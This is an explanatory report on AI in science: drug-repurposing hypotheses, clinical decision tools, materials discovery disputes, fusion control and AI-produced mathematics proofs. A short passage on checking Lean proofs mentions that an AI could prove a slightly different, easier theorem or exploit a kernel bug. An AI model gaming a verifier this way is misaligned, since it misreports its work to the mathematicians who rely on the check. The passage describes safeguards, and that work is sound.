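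A scientist first describes a research goal in ordinary language. One agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses. Another reviews each hypothesis for errors, novelty and whether a laboratory could test it, while a third groups similar ideas so that the final list isn't repetitive. The surviving hypotheses then enter a tournament, in which a ranking agent compares them in pairs, sometimes by simulating a debate between scientists, and picks a winner each time.

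The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each hypothesis starts with 1,200 points and gains or loses some after every comparison. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), so a 200-point lead gives a 76% chance of winning. Beating a higher-rated hypothesis earns more points than beating a lower-rated one. Another agent combines and improves the leading hypotheses and enters the results in the tournament, while a separate agent collects recurring criticisms and passes them to the rest. The system can repeat this cycle for as long as it runs.

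Gemini rates its own hypotheses, so it could give a high rating to one that merely sounds convincing. The developers tested the ratings on difficult science questions with known answers and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. That is reassuring, but open research problems are quite different from questions with known answers. Only laboratory tests could show whether the new hypotheses were any good, and the team arranged three.

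**Leukaemia drugs.** The first test was to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Specialists chose five of the system's suggestions, and three stopped leukaemia cells from growing in the laboratory. One, the melanoma drug binimetinib, halved cell viability in one cell line at only 7 nanomoles per litre. The team then asked the system for compounds nobody had linked to this leukaemia and tested three. One of these, KIRA6, worked in several cell lines.

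Many compounds kill cancer cells in a dish and then fail in patients. Maiti and colleagues had already reported in 2019 that binimetinib did little for patients with one genetic form of this leukaemia. The co-scientist suggested KIRA6 because it blocks a stress-response protein called IRE1α, but KIRA6 also strongly blocks KIT, a protein that drives some leukaemias, so it might work for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis.

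**Liver fibrosis.** Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford ran a better experiment, because it compared the co-scientist's choices with a person's. Peltz wanted drugs for liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. The co-scientist suggested three classes of drug that change which genes are active, and Peltz picked two other drugs himself. His team tested them all on tiny liver-like structures grown from human cells. Two of the three suggested classes reduced scarring, and neither of Peltz's choices did. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already sold for a type of lymphoma and also seemed to help liver cells regenerate. Five choices are far too few to show that the co-scientist picks better than a specialist. Peltz also tested the drugs in his own laboratory, though he did risk finding that his own choices were worse.

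**Bacterial gene transfer.** The most famous test used a question that researchers had already answered. José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London study packets of DNA that spread between bacteria, sometimes carrying genes for antibiotic resistance. These packets build their own protein shell but need a tail from a virus to get into a cell, and a given virus usually infects only a few kinds of bacteria. The researchers wanted to know how the same packets had ended up in very different species. After years of work, they had found that the shells attach to tails from many different viruses, but they hadn't published this when they gave the co-scientist the question and some background. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer.

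### How much was already in the literature

Critics objected that the co-scientist had mostly found things that researchers already knew. Penadés had supplied background that included his team's 2023 paper, whose title says that these packets steal virus tails to spread. The missing step was that the tails could come from viruses that infect other species. Penadés told *New Scientist* that everything had already been published in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together. In the same article, Steven O'Reilly of the British biotechnology company Alcyomics said the liver drugs were already well known to reduce scarring.

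The objection is right about novelty. It also undermines the popular comparison between two days of computing and about a decade of laboratory work. Penadés's team had to find the packets, identify the right question and prove the answer, while the co-scientist was given a well-framed question and only had to suggest an answer. Someone who already knows the answer can also unintentionally reveal it in the wording of the question.

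The system can still be useful despite this objection. Many human discoveries also combine published facts that nobody had put together. Other specialists had access to the relevant papers, and Penadés said the answer hadn't been obvious to his own team, which had lost time by assuming that the packets used tails only from their usual hosts. A tool that reliably found such combinations would be valuable, particularly for drugs that already have safety data. BenevolentAI used the same kind of search to suggest baricitinib for Covid-19, and the drug helped patients within a year.

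Nobody has yet shown that the co-scientist is reliable in this sense. To do so, researchers would need to measure its success rate over a large number of suggestions, have specialists make their own suggestions for the same problems, and have laboratories test both sets without knowing which was which. Peltz's experiment is a small version of this. The cases Google publicised don't give a success rate, because Google selected them.

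### AI advice for doctors and patients

General-purpose models could improve medical care without discovering anything, by helping doctors avoid mistakes or advising people who can't see a doctor. These improvements could arrive much sooner than new drugs, because they don't require a decade of trials for each disease.

OpenAI's largest published study of this kind took place in Nairobi with Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics. Korom and colleagues reported the results in July 2025. A tool based on GPT-4o ran in the background while clinicians filled in a patient's record. It showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for minor concerns and red for serious ones. Clinicians had to read red alerts before continuing, but they still made every decision.

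The study compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed the records of more than 5,000 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Because the doctors worked from written records, part of this improvement may have been in the notes and not in the care. How Penda introduced the tool also mattered, since clinicians often ignored its red warnings until managers began to coach them.

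Patients' health did not measurably improve. When Penda followed up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. The study was too small to settle the question, because detecting such a small difference reliably would require following up about 24,000 patients in each group, more than the whole study had. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so even a real reduction in errors may barely affect the average. Penda and the health nonprofit PATH then set up a randomised trial to measure patients' outcomes directly.

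Google's main system for medical conversations is AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). Tu and colleagues tested it in a study that *Nature* published in 2025. In 159 medical scenarios, actors playing patients held text conversations with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists who read the conversations rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26, including several about empathy. But the format favoured AMIE, because doctors rarely diagnose strangers by text message, and those in the study couldn't examine the patients or see their faces.

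A later study tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. AMIE interviewed 100 adults by text before their appointments, while a doctor watched and could stop the conversation if it became unsafe. The doctor never had to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Reviewers who didn't know which plans came from AMIE judged its diagnoses to be about as good as those of the clinic's doctors, but they found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. The study didn't include a comparison group without the AI interview, so it couldn't show whether the interview improved patients' health.

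Members of the public may get much less from the same technology. Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the AI models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using those models did so less than 35% of the time. They also chose the right kind of help no more often than a control group who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Some of the people using the models left out important symptoms, and others didn't pick the right answer from the several the model gave them.

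These trials tested models from 2024 or early 2025, and today's are much more capable. A better model could fix some of the failures in the Oxford study, for example by asking about symptoms people forget to mention. But the models in that study could already produce the right answer nearly every time, so higher exam scores alone wouldn't have helped. Developers now replace models faster than researchers can run a trial on patients' outcomes, so the best evidence will usually be about a model that is no longer in use.

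Here too, the evidence is stronger for specialised AI than for general-purpose models. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without a program that reads mammograms. Radiologists who used the program found more cancers with far less reading. Over the next two years, cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). No published trial of GPT or Gemini has followed as many patients for as long.

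### The OpenAI Foundation's money

OpenAI can also support medicine with money, which doesn't depend on what its models can do. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors, has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the risks of AI. In March 2026 it said it would invest at least $1 billion over the next year. Only part of that sum is for health, since it also covers the economic effects of AI and community programmes, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*.

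The largest health project announced that spring was a set of grants for Alzheimer's research, worth $100 million. Local News Matters (2026) reports that some of the work will use repeated laboratory experiments to train AI models that look for promising treatments. The University of California, San Francisco, will use AI to analyse patients' blood and other signs of disease, to improve diagnosis and make future trials more efficient. The OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement *Head of AI for Alzheimer's* mentions "hundreds of millions of dollars" for work on the disease over time.

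The OpenAI Foundation has also awarded $50 million to community organisations in the United States, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, and has promised another $50 million. Some of these groups work on health, but the fund isn't for medical research.

The Alzheimer's grants are large for a single disease but only 0.4% of the $25 billion, and foundations usually pay out such grants over several years. Most of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so how much it can give depends on the company's value.

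Gizmodo considers the Alzheimer's programme a more modest and believable version of the claim that AI will cure all diseases, because much of the programme's publicity is about clinical trials and helping to pay for them. That money could help patients even if the AI contributes very little.

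## New materials, fusion energy and automated laboratories

OpenAI and DeepMind expect AI to produce new materials, especially better superconductors. DeepMind also hopes it will help with batteries and fusion power. DeepMind has the longer record in this area, including a much-disputed claim to have discovered millions of new crystals.

### What the companies hope to find

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, so it wastes no energy as heat. Every superconductor known to work at ordinary pressure must be kept below roughly −120 °C, and most must be far colder. Some hydrogen-rich compounds work at or near room temperature, but only at more than a million times atmospheric pressure.

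Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) write in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* that a superconductor that needed neither cooling nor pressure could make medical scans cheaper and cut losses in power grids. They also hope for better batteries, solar cells and computer chips. Kohli (2026), who set up DeepMind's science programme, writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that DeepMind chose to work on materials because it looks for "root node" problems, whose solution would make many other discoveries possible.

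OpenAI's goal is slightly more modest. Its *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) proposes a search for superconductors that work at "higher temperatures and practical pressures", which needn't mean room temperature. The document doesn't mention batteries or fusion, although Altman invested $375 million of his own money in the fusion company Helion in 2021.

Nobody has yet found a superconductor that works at room temperature and normal pressure, with or without AI, despite some headlines to the contrary. The headline of a Taiwanese article, TechNews' *人工幾十年只找到 20 種，AI 一出手就發現兩種室溫超導體新材料* (2026), is about the discovery of two room-temperature superconductors. According to its summary, however, a group led from Aalto University in Finland used machine learning to find two new superconductors, and only hopes the method will eventually lead to one that works at room temperature.

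### How GNoME proposes crystals

DeepMind's main materials system is GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), a specialised scientific model. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) used it to search for inorganic crystals, the kind of solid found in batteries and computer chips.

GNoME estimates whether a crystal is stable, meaning that its atoms couldn't lower their energy by turning into some mixture of other materials. Chemists measure this with the decomposition energy:

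E_d = E_crystal − E_rivals

E_crystal is the crystal's energy per atom. E_rivals is the lowest energy per atom of any mixture of known materials with the same elements in the same proportions. If E_d is negative, the crystal is stable. For example, if the best rival mixture has an energy of −0.80 electronvolts per atom and a new crystal has −0.85, the crystal is stable by 0.05 electronvolts, or 50 millielectronvolts (meV), per atom. If someone later finds a mixture at −0.90, the crystal no longer counts as stable. GNoME's discoveries displaced at least 5,000 materials that existing databases had listed as stable.

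Physicists can calculate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of applying quantum mechanics to many electrons. DFT is too slow for a billion candidates, so DeepMind trained a neural network to predict its results. The network represents a crystal as a graph, with a point for each atom and lines between neighbours. It repeatedly updates its description of each atom using those of its neighbours, then predicts the energy of the whole crystal.

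The candidates came from two methods. In the first, software altered known crystals by replacing some or all of the atoms of one element with atoms of another, which produced more than a billion possibilities. The second started with only a chemical formula. If the network rated a formula as promising, another program generated 100 random arrangements of its atoms. Merchant and colleagues then ran DFT on the best candidates from both methods and added the results to the training data for the next round.

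With the first method, the share of chosen structures that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% in the first round to over 80% after six rounds. With the second method, it rose from under 3% to 33%. DFT is the kind of simulator Hassabis's criteria require, so DeepMind could generate more data whenever it needed to. But the data were calculated rather than measured, so GNoME also learned DFT's mistakes.

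GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known materials. When Merchant and colleagues also compared the new structures with one another, 381,000 remained stable. Researchers previously knew of about 48,000 stable crystals, 20,000 from experiments and the rest from calculations.

Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, described the 2.2 million crystals as nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. Kohli went further in 2026, calling them 800 years' worth of "scientific progress". Both comparisons count crystals whether or not they are useful. Kohli adds that researchers still have to make and test the promising ones.

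The best evidence that GNoME's predictions can be right is that other scientists, while DeepMind was working, made 736 crystals that GNoME had independently predicted. These crystals make up only 0.2% of the stable list, and the scientists made them without GNoME's help, so the matches don't show that it led anyone to a new material. Merchant and colleagues also recalculated the crystals with two or three elements using a more accurate form of DFT, and 84% remained stable.

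### Are the crystals new and useful?

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024. They thought the method was promising but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were all of new, credible and useful. Many entries were known materials with one element swapped for a similar one. Thousands contained rare radioactive elements such as promethium, which rules out almost any practical use.

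DeepMind stood by the paper and replied that scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. This addresses doubts about credibility, at least for those materials, but not about novelty or usefulness.

A long list of predicted crystals can still help researchers find useful ones. Merchant and colleagues picked out 528 crystals that might conduct lithium ions, 25 times as many as an earlier search had found. Such a crystal could replace the flammable liquid in today's lithium batteries. The team also used GNoME's data to train a second network, which simulates how atoms move, and tested whether it could identify good conductors among 623 compositions it had not been trained on. The network became more accurate as the training data grew, but the team checked its results against slower simulations, not measurements on real samples.

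### The A-Lab and its critics

Gerbrand Ceder's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California built a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, to make predicted crystals faster. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported its first results. The paper was published alongside the GNoME paper, and two of GNoME's developers were co-authors. The team took its targets from the Materials Project, a public database, so the experiment didn't directly test GNoME's list. The team used DeepMind's calculations to check that the targets were stable.

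For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five combinations of starting powders, and a second model suggested a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If less than half of the product was the target, another program used the results to plan a better recipe.

One target was CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate. In the early recipes, the powders first formed two other compounds almost as stable as the target, so the final reaction would have released only 8 meV per atom, too little to drive it well. The program found a route through a different intermediate compound that left 77 meV per atom for the last step, and the yield rose by about 70%.

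After 17 days, the team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon pointed to "very serious problems" with the paper, Chemistry World reports. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University led a re-examination of all 41 compounds and of two more that Ceder's group had finished by hand. They concluded in *PRX Energy* in 2024 that the A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials.

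The dispute was about how to identify a powder. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays most strongly at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged. In a process called refinement, chemists propose a structure, calculate the pattern it should produce and adjust the details until the calculated and measured patterns agree. Palgrave and Schoop's group found that many of the A-Lab's automatic refinements fitted the data badly.

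They also found a problem with the predictions, which came from DFT calculations that put every atom in a definite place. In a predicted crystal containing iron and chromium, each metal has its own positions, but in a real crystal the two often share the same positions at random. The patterns of the ordered and disordered versions can be very similar, sometimes differing only in a few faint peaks. Palgrave and Schoop's group judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered materials that chemists already knew.

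Ceder initially replied that their analysis hadn't been peer reviewed and contained errors. But he conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality" refinement, according to VentureBeat, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

*Nature* later published an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, and stopped counting four others as successes because the X-ray evidence was inconclusive. That leaves 36 successes out of 57, or 63%. Reviewers checked the new analysis, and the paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". The old figures still appear, for example in the 2026 review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories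 for Accelerating Materials Discovery*.

In the correction, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues withdrew the claim of discovery but maintained that the robots usually made the intended materials. That depends on a fairly generous definition of success. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes, and many of the samples contained prominent by-products.

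Only 30% of the A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their target. Of the 17 compounds it couldn't make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow, and the team made two of these by regrinding the samples and heating them to higher temperatures. In three other cases, the stability calculations were probably wrong. Szymanski and colleagues also found no clear relationship between a target's calculated stability and the A-Lab's success in making it. All the targets were stable or nearly so, so DFT may still be good at excluding hopeless candidates. But it didn't help much in choosing among the rest, and GNoME's list has 381,000 such candidates.

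### From a new compound to a working wire

The A-Lab's robots identified their samples but didn't test whether the materials conducted electricity well or had any other useful property. Szymanski and colleagues found a better recipe for CaFe₂P₂O₉, for example, but didn't show that the compound was useful.

The superconductor yttrium barium copper oxide (YBCO) is an example of what happens after a material is first made. Researchers discovered it by experiment in early 1987, and it was so easy to make that other laboratories could mix the powders, heat them and have their own samples within days. YBCO superconducts below about −180 °C, so liquid nitrogen, which boils at −196 °C, can cool it enough. Earlier superconductors had generally needed liquid helium, which is much more expensive.

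YBCO is a brittle ceramic made up of small grains. If neighbouring grains are out of line by ten degrees, the current that can pass between them falls roughly tenfold. Engineers solved this by growing a film of YBCO, or a close chemical relative, on metal tape in a way that lines up the grains. The film is one or two thousandths of a millimetre thick. They took around two decades to learn to make the tape in long lengths, and it is still expensive.

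In 2021, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and its spin-off Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) used about 270 kilometres of such tape to build a large magnet for fusion research. The magnet reached a field of 20 tesla, several times that of a typical hospital scanner. YBCO had been discovered 34 years earlier. An AI that had predicted the compound in 1987 would have saved very little of that time, because most of it was spent on manufacturing. AI that helped engineers grow better films might have saved more.

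Predicting a better material of this type is also harder than predicting a stable crystal. Physicists still disagree about why copper oxides superconduct at such high temperatures, so no calculation can predict how well a new one will superconduct as reliably as DFT predicts stability. DeepMind and OpenAI will need experiments to find out.

### DeepMind's laboratory in Britain

DeepMind wants to run these experiments itself. In December 2025, Hassabis and colleagues announced that DeepMind would set up an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026, its first in the country. They said researchers would oversee the work while robots made and examined hundreds of materials a day, compared with about 21 experiments a day at the A-Lab. The laboratory will be fully integrated with Gemini, and superconductors are one of its main targets, according to Fortune (2025).

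According to an undated Google DeepMind job advertisement, *Materials Laboratory Scientist, Thin Films, DeepMind*, the laboratory will grow thin films that contain many different compositions, so that researchers can screen thousands of them on a single wafer. The results will help the AI choose what to make next. DeepMind also wants applicants with experience of measuring electrical and magnetic properties. This design comes closer to finding useful materials than the A-Lab's did, because researchers can check directly whether a film superconducts. They would still have to confirm that the material works in larger pieces, since a thin film can behave differently.

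Artem Mishchenko, a physicist known for work on layered materials, has led the laboratory's creation since November 2025, according to the University of Manchester's *Prof. Artem Mischenko*. The job advertisement describes the laboratory as still being set up, and DeepMind had not announced its opening by early December 2026.

Even a finished automated laboratory will probably need plenty of human supervision. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, that turns a scientist's goal into instructions for a robot. The system checks its own instructions for errors but still needs an expert to supervise it.

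### OpenAI's superconductor campaign

OpenAI is relying on laboratories run by others. On July 22, 2026, it announced its support for the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme to double the productivity of American research within a decade. OpenAI plans two large campaigns with government laboratories and universities, one of them on superconductors. That campaign would combine OpenAI's general-purpose models with simulations, experiments and the knowledge of materials scientists.

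OpenAI committed $3 million worth of access to its models across the two campaigns. That is a small sum for experimental science, although the national laboratories already have the equipment and staff. In its announcement, OpenAI gave no target temperature or deadline, didn't name the participating laboratories, and said only that the campaigns are "intended" to include this work. It had reported no results by early December.

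The other campaign would study which scientific problems AI can already help solve with existing knowledge and data, and which "still require evidence from the physical world". Superconductor research needs both existing knowledge and physical evidence. A general-purpose model can read decades of papers and suggest compounds that specialists have overlooked, much as DeepMind's co-scientist did with drugs. Someone then has to make each compound, cool it and measure its resistance. As in GPT-5's work on DNA cloning, the model would get each result quickly enough to learn from many attempts.

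### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the Sun. To do this on Earth, most projects heat two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, to over 100 million °C. At that temperature they form a plasma, a gas of charged particles. In a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine, powerful magnets keep the plasma away from the walls. Operators have to adjust the magnets constantly because the plasma can become unstable within milliseconds.

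DeepMind first worked on this control problem. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues reported in *Nature* that an AI controller had operated a research tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. They trained it in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. On the real machine, it adjusted the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second and held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate droplets. The controller succeeded, but the tokamak is a small one for studying plasma and can't produce useful energy.

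In October 2025, DeepMind announced a partnership with CFS, which is building a larger tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. SPARC is meant to show net energy gain, with fusion in the plasma releasing more energy than the machine uses to heat it. Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reports that CFS will begin by simulating SPARC's plasma with TORAX, a free program from DeepMind. According to Digital Watch's *AI and fusion combine to accelerate clean energy breakthroughs*, researchers can run millions of virtual experiments to look for the most efficient ways to run SPARC before it starts. The companies also plan to test whether DeepMind's software can help operate SPARC. Commercial Fusion notes that DeepMind isn't changing the machine's core design.

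TORAX's predictions for SPARC will remain untested until the machine runs. At the time of the announcement, CFS expected to turn it on fully in late 2026 or early 2027. Its first commercial plant, in Virginia, should supply 400 megawatts to the grid from the early 2030s, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Alphabet has invested in CFS since 2021 and agreed to buy 200 megawatts of the plant's planned output.

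Better control could help a fusion plant run longer and produce more power, but the plant would also have to make its own tritium, which is extremely scarce, and its walls would have to withstand years of bombardment by neutrons. Engineers can only partly test solutions to these problems in simulation. SPARC can be relatively small because of the strong magnets that CFS makes from superconducting tape, a technology that engineers developed without modern AI.

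## OpenAI's forecast of small discoveries in 2026, and what happened in mathematics

Mathematicians can test an idea without a laboratory or a clinical trial, and in 2026 AI advanced much faster in mathematics than in medicine or materials. It also advanced faster than OpenAI had expected.

In *AI progress and recommendations*, posted on November 6, 2025, OpenAI said it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" that in "2028 and beyond" there would be systems that could make more significant ones, though it added that it could be wrong. It was interested both in discoveries that AI makes alone and in those it helps people make.

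OpenAI had a recent reason to be cautious. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind more than a thousand problems, some very hard and others that hardly anyone had tried. Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, runs a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, senior people at OpenAI, including Kevin Weil, the head of its science team, posted on X that GPT-5 had solved several of the open problems. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) puts the number at ten and reports that Bloom corrected the claim within days.

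GPT-5 had found old papers in which mathematicians had solved the problems. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, but the executives took it to mean that none existed. Hassabis called the episode embarrassing, and Weil and his colleagues deleted their posts.

Finding forgotten papers is still useful because it saves researchers from struggling with a problem that someone has already solved, as Weil pointed out in a January 2026 interview summarised in The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*. Asked about groundbreaking discoveries, he said, "I don't think models are there yet."

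### The first solved problems

By the time of that interview, AI had already made a discovery of about the size OpenAI had forecast. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved an Erdős problem "more or less autonomously", this time without an existing solution to copy. Tao warned against reading too much into the result, because many Erdős problems have had little serious attention, and one that has been open for 50 years is not necessarily hard. He estimated that AI tools could solve only 1–2% of open problems with minimal human help.

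In February, OpenAI tried First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors had found the answers but kept them secret, so a model couldn't look them up and repeat the October mistake. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives its attempts at all ten. After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Another, which it had been confident about, turned out to be wrong. Specialists had to spend time checking the answers, a serious limitation because a model could write proofs faster than people could read them.

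The first result that impressed mathematicians widely came in May, six months after OpenAI's forecast. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. An unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample, which nine mathematicians, including Bloom, verified. This was already hard to call a very small discovery, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites the unit distance problem as evidence that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematical research on its own.

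### How a computer checks a proof

Most of the later results came with a machine-checked proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. For example, Lean can check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. If a = j + j and b = k + k, then a + b = (j + k) + (j + k), so a + b is even. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms or something already proved. If the proof had used j × k instead of j + k, the kernel would have rejected it.

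Long proofs work the same way, with many more steps. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", which makes Lean accept a statement without proof. A finished proof must contain no such gaps.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has set out for checking any proof an AI writes in Lean. Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem in ordinary language? Does the code run? Does it prove the statement it is supposed to prove? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Software can answer the last three, but a person has to answer the first, because an AI could write a flawless proof of a slightly different and much easier theorem. A statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so checking it takes much less time than reading the whole argument.

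### Google DeepMind's route

DeepMind worked with Lean earlier than most. Its AlphaProof system learned by reinforcement learning, attempting millions of problems written in Lean. Whenever the kernel accepted a proof, the system adjusted its neural network to make similar steps more likely. AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, while the students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

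A year later DeepMind entered Gemini Deep Think, a version of its general-purpose model that explores several lines of reasoning before answering. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English within the contest's time limit, and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI got the same score on the same problems with what Scientific American also described as a general-purpose reasoning model. Both models scored higher than a specialised system had a year earlier. In predicting protein structures, however, specialised models are still far ahead of general-purpose ones.

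AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines Gemini with an automatic scorer. It suits problems where the answer is a construction that a computer can measure, such as an arrangement of points or a recipe for a calculation. It works in a loop:

1. A mathematician supplies a simple starting program and a second program that scores its output.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a promising program from its collection and asks Gemini to change the code.
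3. A computer runs the new program and the scorer grades the result.
4. AlphaEvolve keeps the best programs, along with some that work differently, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea. Then it returns to step 2.

Gemini can make many foolish suggestions without doing harm, because the scorer discards them.

One of AlphaEvolve's first results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, or tables of numbers, with fewer multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for such methods, and the program found one with 48 that also works for complex numbers. The saving is only 2%, but nobody had beaten Strassen's method for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in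 56 years.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports on a broader test, in which Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and his colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known answer on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought a specialist could have found any one of the improvements, but AlphaEvolve let one small team work on dozens of problems in different fields. The improvements are very small discoveries of the kind that OpenAI forecast, and DeepMind's system made them before OpenAI published its forecast.

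AlphaEvolve can show that a better construction exists, but it can't by itself explain why or prove that nothing better is possible. DeepMind returned to proofs for those tasks, and in May 2026 its researchers described an agent that uses a language model to propose arguments and Lean to check each step. It solved nine open Erdős problems, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). But the most famous proofs of the year came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

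### From ten problems to 722 manuscripts

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had each been open for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits an internal version of Astra, which the company released in September. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote every argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the code contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

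OpenAI said that finding all the solutions cost about $2,000 in computing at its public prices. The blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success. Without that number, the ten proofs are a poor guide to how often the model succeeds, though they are no less correct.

Five weeks later, OpenAI solved a far more important problem. On September 8, it announced a proof that a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed at some point while obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether this was possible, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

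Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents worked together for 88 hours and exchanged almost five million messages, at a cost of several million dollars. If all the agents ran throughout, this amounts to about a century of agent time. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that only one Millennium problem had been solved before.

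The agents built on a method developed by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which stacks an infinite series of well-behaved flows so that together they blow up. Their version needed an external force on the fluid that was too irregular for the prize rules, and the remaining step was to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

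OpenAI also admitted that it had started on the problem because of rumours about a rival effort by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from work he had done using OpenAI's own models. OpenAI denied all the allegations about the proof's origins. The dispute is about credit and does not affect whether the theorem is true. The theorem has no immediate practical uses, because the equations only approximate real fluids, which consist of molecules.

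OpenAI's largest release came on October 6, when it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), it had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, in most cases with a single prompt. This time the number of problems attempted is known, and the success rate is about 9%, well above the 1–2% that Tao had estimated in January. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI chose the problems and counted partial progress.

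OpenAI withdrew three of the released papers because a sign error in one invalidated it and two others that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised another 14, as 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports. Only about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, by Buzzard's account, and in mid-November nobody had yet run the full set of checks on many of those. Mathematicians have to check the papers without Lean code by reading the arguments.

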